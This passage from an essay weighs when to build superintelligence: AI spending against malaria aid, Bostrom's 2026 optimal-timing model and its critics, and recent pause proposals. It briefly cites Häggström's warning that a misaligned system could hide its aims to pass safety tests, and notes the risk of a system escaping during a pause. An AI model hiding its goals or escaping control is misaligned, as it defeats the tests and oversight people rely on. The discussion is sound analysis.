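A defender of rapid progress could answer that spending on AI will save more lives in the end. Suppose it brings forward the day when superintelligence ends nearly all deaths. At $5,000 a life, each day gained is worth $850 million if success is certain and $85 million if the chance of success is 10%. The table shows how much sooner that day would have to come to justify $400 billion of spending.

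| Chance that AI ends nearly all deaths | Value of each day gained | Time that $400 billion must gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $850 million | 1.3 years |
| 50% | $425 million | 2.6 years |
| 10% | $85 million | 13 years |
| 1% | $8.5 million | 129 years |

An optimist might believe that a year of heavy investment brings superintelligence two or three years closer. But to justify the spending this way, someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending nearly all deaths would have to believe that it brings superintelligence thirteen years closer, which is much harder to believe.

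The calculation leaves out the risk that hurrying might kill everyone, which would be a strong reason not to hurry. On the other hand, it also leaves out that a person cured of ageing might live for centuries, while a child saved from malaria gains an ordinary lifetime, and that data centres do useful work in the meantime. The comparison with bed nets also fails at this scale, because at $5,000 a life, $400 billion would save 80 million people a year, more than the number who die.

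Most of the money also belongs to investors who expect a profit. If Microsoft cancelled a data centre, its shareholders would not spend the savings on malaria. The objection about money is therefore much stronger against donors and governments, who choose between causes. A donor can save about one life by giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, while the same sum would make no noticeable difference to an AI company. Aaronson made a similar point about talent, saying that enough clever people were already worrying about the singularity.

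Much less money goes into making AI safe, so an extra donation there might make more difference. It could also come at the expense of the poor, as Thorstad suggests, because some of the same donors pay for both. The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announces an increase from $100 million a year to $175 million. The new amount is half of the $350 million it gave in 2022, so Thorstad may be right, though a donor can have other reasons for changing its budget. Other donors have more than made up the difference. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, 49% more than the year before and the most in its history.

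Cuts in government aid have cost the poor far more than any shift of donations to AI safety. The Life You Can Save (2026), a non-profit that fights extreme poverty, reports that funding for global health is falling from $80.3 billion to a projected $36.2 billion by 2030. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026) describes a medical charity in northern Cameroon that had to withdraw from ten of the fourteen health centres where it worked in one area after the American government decided to dismantle its aid agency, USAID. GiveWell replaced the charity's lost money for a year with a $1.9 million grant, but it had found only about $50 million for all such emergencies, compared with a gap of tens of billions. The government didn't make these cuts to pay for AI, and moving donors' money back from AI safety would fill very little of the gap.

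### Does talk of doomsday distract people?

When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been warning of present risks for years and that we should concentrate on those. An article in Scientific American accused AI companies of using pseudoscience to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Critics who say this usually worry about biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

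The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, asks why we shouldn't care about both present and future risks. He admits that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason for the people who study each to work together.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, warning that AI could bring catastrophe. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments,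 they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the ratings for present harms. In the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this effect was weaker in the third. Participants thought present harms much more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

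One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They ran the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, partly to check such results, and found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

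These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harm. But the critics are mainly concerned about how governments and researchers spend their time. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software, and experiments on newspaper readers can't show how often that happens. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, shows that legislators can deal with both, since it has rules for AI in hiring and policing and others for the most capable models.

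Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue that such warnings have not mobilised people for long. They find that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, people who fear extinction would help their own cause by also talking about present harm.

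### Who would get the benefits?

Early trials in poor countries give some grounds for hope. In Nairobi, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics, tested a program that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to fifteen clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the program. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. An independent trial would be more convincing, since OpenAI supplied the underlying model.

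In Benin City, Nigeria, World Bank researchers studied an after-school programme in which secondary school pupils practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. After six weeks, their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of similar pupils outside the programme. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But the other pupils had no extra lessons, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from spending more time on English.

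A trial with Kenyan business owners supports Gebru and Torres's worry. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave the owners the same free AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no improvement on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

Access to the internet and AI tools is far from equal. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Microsoft estimates that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "global North" used AI tools in the second half of that year, compared with 14% in the global South, a slightly wider gap than in the first half.

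The best reply is that economic growth has done more than charity to reduce poverty. More than a third of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and much of the fall since then came from growth in Asia. In China alone, about 800 million people escaped extreme poverty in forty years. The economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay studied 92 countries and found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rose, on average, at the same rate as everyone else's. Faster growth could therefore greatly help the poor even if nobody set out to do so.

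In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "dream scenario" in which the economies of poor countries grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, an economy becomes six times as large in about ten years, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa close to China's present income per person. China's economy grew by about 10% a year on average in its best decades. Amodei is more confident about health, and thinks that within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, poor countries could be healthier than rich countries are today. He doesn't expect any of this to happen without deliberate effort, and he names corruption as an obstacle.

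However, China reduced poverty through growth at home, where factories hired people who had been farming. Growth in rich countries has helped people elsewhere less. Since 1990, rich countries have become much richer, while the number of extremely poor people in sub-Saharan Africa has risen. If machines in America can do the work that factories and call centres in poor countries would have done, AI might even prevent those countries from reducing poverty the way China did.

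New inventions also don't help people who never receive them. Oral rehydration salts, which stop children from dying of diarrhoea, have been available since the 1970s and cost well under a dollar, but fewer than half of the children who need them get them. A third of Nigerian infants missed at least one recommended vaccine in 2021. When effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996, they cost more than $10,000 a year, and most Africans who needed them waited about a decade. Generic manufacturers then cut the price to roughly $100 a year, donors paid for much of the treatment, and about 30 million people now take the drugs.

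The history of HIV drugs is a fair guide to how medicines invented by AI might spread. They would probably reach poor people eventually, but many would die first. Superintelligence might shorten the wait by finding single-dose treatments that are cheap to make. Somebody would still have to pay to deliver them, and donors can't cover the cost of all the nets and medicines that malaria charities could use.

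### Should the poor want it sooner?

Bostrom argues that concern for the poor is a reason to launch superintelligence sooner. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should. Those who are badly off have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and the old and sick may die before a later launch. Many philosophers also think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian should favor an earlier launch than someone who weighs everybody's interests equally.

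Bostrom disputes the argument that people in poor countries can wait because they are younger on average. He notes that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The youth of poor countries narrows the gap in the years people have left, but doesn't close it.

The argument also depends on who counts as badly off. If we count people with a short life ahead as badly off, prioritarianism favours the old, who want an earlier launch. But if we think seventy years make a full life and later years add little, the old have already had their share. Priority then goes to the young, who have more to lose from a failed launch, so we should wait longer. Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life because he thinks people undervalue later years only because of the illness and loneliness that now go with them. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds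 of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health.

The weakest point in Bostrom's argument is the assumption that the poor will share in the gains. Suppose, ignoring length of life, that a comfortable person's life scores 8 and a poor person's scores 2, that success would raise both to 10, and that failure would kill both. The comfortable person should accept the gamble if the chance of failure is below 20%, and the poor person should accept it if the chance is below 80%. But if success would raise the poor person's life only from 2 to 2.5, she too should refuse any risk above 20%. If she would gain nothing, she should refuse any risk at all. Bostrom's argument about the worst off therefore depends on who would gain, but he says that question lies outside his paper, though he mentions that people in the country that leads AI development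 might do better than others.

The argument for hurrying for the sake of the poor also assumes that they will otherwise stay as badly off as they are. A baby in a malarial region may have too little time left to wait, but a bed net or a course of medicine could protect her without any gamble. The more governments and donors relieve poverty now, the more the poor have to lose from a failed launch and the less reason there is to hurry for their sake.

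The poor would bear the risk without a say in the decision. A few companies and governments, mostly in the United States and China, will decide when to launch, and hardly any of the world's poorest people can vote for or against them. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. The same objection applies to delay, since nobody would ask a woman dying of tuberculosis in Malawi whether she agreed to a pause.

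Surveys offer limited evidence that people in poorer countries would favour rapid AI development. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that about 80% of respondents in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 40% in the United States. But Ipsos asked about ordinary products, not about risking everyone's life, and its Indonesian respondents were more urban and better educated than most Indonesians.

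### Certain needs and speculative ones

An ordinary expected-value calculation already gives speculative benefits less weight, but people who put certain needs first usually think uncertainty should reduce that weight further.

Saving lives with bed nets is also a gamble, in a sense, but researchers have measured in trials how much nets reduce deaths, and there have been no trials of superintelligence. The nets in Guinea protected 1,431 people to prevent about one death, and nobody will ever know which person they saved.

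Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, explained in 2011 why this difference matters. He argued that we should combine any estimate with what we already believed about similar projects, and that a very unreliable estimate should hardly change our minds. Suppose we think that most good projects are about as cost-effective as nets, which we score at 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A calculation then gives an AI project a score of 100. If the calculation has a standard error of 10, the usual statistical formula gives our prior belief a hundred times as much weight as the calculation, and we should expect the project to score about 2. With a standard error of 100, we should expect about 1.01. But if the 100 came from a good trial with a standard error of 1, we should expect about 50.

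The result depends heavily on the prior belief, which the formula assumes is a bell curve. On that curve, a project a hundred times as good as nets is practically impossible. Such projects may be rare, but the final campaign against smallpox was one. It cost about $300 million and ended a disease that had been killing around two million people a year. Anyone who assumed a bell curve would have ignored a correct forecast of this success. Yet the World Health Organization had begun an equally ambitious campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, and abandoned it in 1969. Karnofsky's warning still applies to confident estimates of how many lives superintelligence would save, though it doesn't justify treating those estimates as worthless.

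Price argues that speculative dangers deserve different treatment from speculative benefits, because the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put the actual risk at around one in 100. An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion. Price suggests that we should want AI to be at least as safe as commercial flights, which have about one serious accident in ten million. He acknowledges that this reasoning could prohibit almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough disaster, but replies that the probabilities AI experts give for catastrophe are nowhere near tiny.

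Price gives a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a donor also needs to know how much to spend on reducing it. Research that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the people now alive, in expectation. At $5,000 a life, it would be worth $40 million. Someone who thought the danger fifty times less likely, perhaps after reading Thorstad, might expect the same research to save only 160 people, and should pay no more than $800,000. Both figures would be much higher on the impersonal view, which also counts future generations. But nobody can measure a reduction of one in a million, so Karnofsky's warning applies to safety research too.

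Hurrying AI for its benefits is still importantly different from spending money to make it safe. If we spend the money on bed nets this year, we can usually still have the benefits of AI later, although some people will have died in the meantime. But we can't undo an extinction, and companies are building more capable AI whether or not donors pay attention to the danger. Karnofsky himself came to think the danger was serious enough to work on full-time, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

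## How long to wait: Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Suppose superintelligence could save billions of lives but could also kill everyone. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make it safe, but about 62 million people die in that year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to find the point at which waiting another year would do more harm than good. He counts only people alive today and sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

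### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who always faced that risk would live another 1,400 years on average.

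Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. For example, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would raise the average from 40 years to 56, because the other 4% of cases bring such long lives.

This tolerance for risk depends on the assumed cure for ageing. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, launching would increase life expectancy overall only if the risk was below 33%. If quality of life is also counted, and those 60 years were twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

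### A rule for when to launch

Bostrom next allows the launch to happen at any date, and assumes that the risk falls steadily as safety research advances. The best date depends on four numbers:

- *m*₀ is the rate at which people die before the launch. A life expectancy of 40 years gives 1/40, or 0.025 a year.
- *m*₁ is the rate at which they die after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or 0.000714 a year.
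- *p*₀ is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which that probability falls. If it falls by 10% a year, from 50% to 45% and so on, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

The best number of years to wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is negative, the launch should happen at once.

The formula compares what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. Suppose the risk has fallen to 18.6% and is still falling by 10% a year. Another year of safety research would save about 2% of the population, in expectation. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them, again 2% of the population, would have survived a launch. So at 18.6% it makes no difference whether to launch now or slightly later. It is better to wait if the risk is higher and to launch if it is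 lower.

A starting risk of 5% is low enough to launch at once. A 20% risk takes about 0.7 years to fall far enough, and a 50% risk takes 9.4 years. A launch after the 9.4-year wait still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Launch when risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
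| 10% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In the model, an early launch is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. Fast research removes most of the danger after a short wait, while slow research reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% of its value each year, another year of research would save about 0.5% of the population on average, while 1.25% would die who would have survived a launch. The model therefore implies launching immediately despite the 50% risk, which is hard to accept even for someone who agrees with each step.

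The model also has too many people dying in the near future. Its death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. That rate gives the right life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate of about 0.8%, the same formula makes launching the best choice only when the risk is below about 6%. The wait rises from 9.4 years to 20 if the risk starts at 50%, and from 0.7 years to 11 if it starts at 20%. These longer waits are somewhat overestimated, because people would age in the meantime and more of them would die each year. But Bostrom's simplification clearly makes an early launch look better than it should.

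Doubts about the cure for ageing lengthen the best wait less than one might expect. With Bostrom's other figures and an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if a safe superintelligence is certain to give people 1,400 years of life. It rises to 11.5 years if the chance of this is only 10% and people otherwise have 40 years left, and to 22 years if the chance is 1%. It is 19.5 years if success is certain but adds only 20 years to each life. A life expectancy of a million years would shorten the wait only to 9.1 years, because the main concern is already to survive until a successful launch.

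If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer to build it. Bostrom imagines a treatment that, within five years, reduces age-related decline by 90%. Over 50 years of safety research, people would then face no more risk of death than they now face in less than ten years. He thinks such a treatment is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. Someone who wants to save the people now alive therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing, which doesn't carry the same risk of killing everyone.

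### Impatience, better lives and aversion to risk

The basic model gives a year of life in the thirty-first century the same weight as one next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, at which a year of life 50 years from now counts for about a fifth as much as a year now. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and one of 40 is worth about 18, so the longer life is 1.8 times as valuable as the shorter one instead of 35 times. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

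Discounting lengthens the best wait if life after the launch is only longer, but shortens it if life is also much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon. In the table, the risk again falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
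| 3% discount rate, life afterwards ten times as good | None | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good, some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even an infinitely good new life wouldn't justify every risk. With the same discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would still be 3.6 years. A patient who expects a wonderful life after an operation has all the more reason to wait for a better surgeon, if she is likely to survive until then.

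Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss if winning only doubled the years they had left. Bostrom allows for this by assuming that the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. In his middle case, value is proportional to length raised to the power 0.74. A life twice as long is then about 1.7 times as good, so the coin toss is a bad bet. He bases the exponent on studies of how people value length of life, where it usually falls between 0.65 and 0.85.

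This is still a very mild aversion to risk. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin toss if winning multiplied her remaining years by 2.6. With 40 years left, she would accept a 50% chance of dying immediately in return for a 50% chance of living another 102 years. Many people would refuse that bet, and they could do so without following maximin, under which they would refuse it however large the prize.

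### Tests and a short, late pause

The calculations so far assume that the launcher knows the risk exactly. Bostrom also considers a launcher who initially thinks a finished system is equally likely to have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of killing everyone. The launcher repeatedly tests the system as safety research reduces the danger. The chance that the system fails each test equals the chance that launching it would be catastrophic.

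The launcher's average estimate of the risk starts at 50%. A single test of this kind at the outset would lower it to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best policy is therefore to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the average wait after the system is ready is short but greater than zero. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

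The assumption that dangerous systems usually fail tests may be too optimistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might understand its situation well enough to hide them. He says there is growing evidence of such awareness in existing systems. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing tests, the launcher might learn very little from a series of passes.

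Bostrom's advice to go quickly at first and slowly at the end comes from a version of his calculation in which the pace of safety research varies. Before anyone has built the system, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

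An invented example shows how this changes the best wait. A finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. For three months the risk falls at 90% a year, which brings it to 11%. For the next year it falls at 50% a year, to less than 6%. After that it falls at only 10% a year, and the launcher should stop waiting, because at that rate any risk below 19% is low enough to launch. The best pause is therefore 15 months, and the risk at launch is less than a third of what it would have been if it had fallen at 10% a year throughout.

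It may then be worth hurrying to build the system to reach the period of rapid progress sooner. But Bostrom assumes this rapid progress, and supports the assumption with plausible reasons rather than measurements. The model also treats a finished system as harmless until someone launches it, so it leaves out the chance that the system escapes or is stolen during the pause. If the period before launch is dangerous in other ways, for instance because slightly weaker AI makes it easier to build biological weapons, a long pause becomes less attractive. Bostrom finds that doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause shortens the best wait slightly.

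### If future generations count

The calculation gives very different results on the impersonal view, which Bostrom used in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to estimate what is lost by delaying space settlement. Our part of the universe, the Virgo Supercluster, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them means the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. Despite the size of this loss, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed.

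His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would also lose 1%, on average. So it would be worth waiting ten million years to make humanity's survival one percentage point more likely.

In the earlier example, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula was when the risk had fallen from 50% to 19%. One more year of research would reduce the risk by nearly two more percentage points, which on the impersonal view is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. If nothing else threatened humanity and the risk kept falling by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 170 years. By then, another year would reduce the risk by less than one in a billion.

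Other things do threaten humanity, and superintelligence might protect us from them. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarises in a footnote, compares the one-off risk of launching with the risk of extinction that builds up from other causes while we wait. Binder's rule is very similar to Bostrom's, but uses the yearly chance of human extinction instead of the yearly death rate of individuals. The table applies both rules to a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

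| What each year of waiting costs | Launch when risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 0.8% of people now alive die (roughly the present rate) | 6% | 20 years |
| A 1% chance of extinction from other causes | 9% | 17 years |
| A 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 38 years |

The person-affecting and impersonal views therefore needn't lead to launch dates millions of years apart. On the impersonal view, the wait depends mainly on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence. Someone who holds that view and thinks nuclear war and engineered diseases have a 1% chance each year of ending the human race should launch superintelligence at about the same time as someone who cares only about people now alive and uses the real death rate.

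Giving future generations even a little weight could justify a much longer wait than in Bostrom's basic model, because the losses from waiting grow slowly at first. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the basic model is 9.4 years, and people now alive would live an average of about 910 more years. Waiting 20 years would reduce that average by about a tenth, to 813 years, but would lower the chance of extinction from 19% to 6%.

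Bostrom had already said in his 2003 paper that the person-affecting view favours speed more than the impersonal view does. If people now alive might live long enough to enjoy advanced technology, he argued, anyone who puts them first has to weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off, so Bostrom changed his mind less than many readers assumed.

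### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones examined a similar choice in a 2024 paper on economic growth and existential risk. In his model, using advanced AI makes people richer every year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner decides how long to keep using it. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A second income is worth a great deal to someone who can barely afford food but almost nothing to a billionaire.

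The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and that AI would make everyone ten times as rich. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to her, the planner should accept a one-off risk of extinction of up to 28%. If it cuts that value to a quarter, the limit is 13%, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who expects AI to bring only wealth might refuse a gamble that Bostrom's model accepts, since people who are already comfortable would gain little from more money and could lose their lives.

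Longer life justifies more risk than greater wealth does, because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra purchases. In the example with the 13% limit, making everyone ten times as rich and also doubling their remaining years would raise the limit to 57%. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner also accepts much more risk when AI reduces mortality. The case for a gamble therefore depends more on medicine than on economic growth, and someone who expects AI to make the world rich without curing many diseases should be much more cautious.

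### What people would agree to

Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he found the paper shocking. One of his complaints is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. If we asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects she would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

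Häggström is probably right that most people would refuse. Some might reconsider if they remembered that they were going to die anyway, but he objects to the argument that we may launch because people are confused about what they want. He calls this paternalism, and though he doesn't reject all paternalism, he rejects a kind that could kill everyone. But if people insisted on a risk of no more than 1%, and the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, they would have to wait 37 years. At the present rate, about 2.3 billion people would die in that time.

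The 95% figure comes from an extreme case in the basic model, in which safety research makes no progress at all and the only alternative to launching immediately is never to launch. Bostrom also has tables that combine a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good and some aversion to risk. In those, if research makes no progress, launching is still best at a risk of 50%, but never launching is best at 80% or 95%. Häggström's complaint about people's preferences applies to 50% as well.

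Häggström also thinks nobody should launch without consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he considers the support of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. He finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent. The omission is serious because the paper compares the launch to surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent.

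The exclusion of future generations is a related problem. Häggström and many others alive today care about people who are not yet born, so a calculation that respected the preferences of existing people would have to include that concern. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but only for relatives already alive. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. The hope that humanity will continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone hopes that it won't.

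One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, imagined earlier generations using the paper's reasoning. Suppose a generation with 40 years left had a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of causing human extinction. Its expected lifespan would rise from 40 years to 70, so the gamble would be worth taking under the now-or-never model. Everyone alive today should be glad that no earlier generation could take it, because it would probably have prevented them from being born.

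The paper also treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population. Bostrom says in a footnote that his figure for the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. On the person-affecting view, both cases mean the same number of expected deaths, but if half of humanity survived, future generations could still exist. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill four billion people so that the other four billion could live for 1,400 years. This comparison shows how much the model leaves out by counting only years of life, though it doesn't refute the model, because part of the horror is at deliberate killing rather than at taking a risk.

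Failure might also be worse than death. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, and says this could make a higher chance of failure tolerable. But he doesn't consider that people might survive under a permanent tyranny or in great pain, which would make failure less tolerable than he calculates.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of members in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which ethical theories bargain with each other. If ethics is complicated, he said, we may need to work out separately what each part implies.

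Considering one moral view at a time is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and Bostrom had earlier done the same for the impersonal view. But a member of parliament also needs to know how much the others would object to her proposal. The paper estimates what people now alive would gain by launching earlier, but not what future generations would lose. On LessWrong, Bostrom conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, and that he had "lamely" left that analysis for possible future work.

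Bostrom responded more directly to the complaint that the comparison with surgery ignores what the patient wants. He said the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still help her by analysing the risks and benefits. He added that the decision about AI will probably not come from a morally ideal or fully legitimate process, so the practical question is how people with some influence should use it. This defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand for consent. If the process is likely to be illegitimate, anyone whose paper will influence it could at least say what a legitimate one would require.

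Another reader thought people might want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He pointed out that most people already use devices they don't understand, and that even physicists lack a theory of quantum gravity.

Häggström suspects that the paper's limited scope will serve as a "deniability clause". If anyone calls the paper reckless, Bostrom can say he was only following one view to its conclusion, while enthusiasts quote the results as support for going faster. A reader on LessWrong made the same prediction, and Bostrom admitted it was plausible. He said he had no particular talent for controlling how people used his work, and that trying much harder might destroy whatever value it had.

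Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy, but he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson for readers who want one. People remember a slogan more easily than its conditions, so Häggström's worry about how they will use the paper is justified, even though the paper contains the necessary warnings.

Bostrom declines to recommend a policy because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. Companies and governments want different things, and any attempt to speed up or slow down AI will have other effects too. A pause that would be ideal if everyone observed it might do more harm than good if some countries cheated, and the formula gives no way to estimate how likely that is.

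## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to pause or slow AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies carried on. Later proposals to slow AI range from a worldwide ban with no end date to a short wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

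### Five proposals

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most sweeping proposal. According to Bostrom, their 2025 book calls for a treaty between nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would last indefinitely, though they suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses might eventually help humanity build superintelligence safely.

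The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The ban would not affect today's chatbots, but the Statement doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a company could go, or who would decide that scientists agreed. Its demand for public support is close to Häggström's demand for consent.

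On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, in case they are needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

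Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the vagueness was useful because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. He reproduces a count of signatories as 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

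Soares thought it too mild. He said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. This is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty before acting. Bostrom would add that people are also dying now, without advanced AI.

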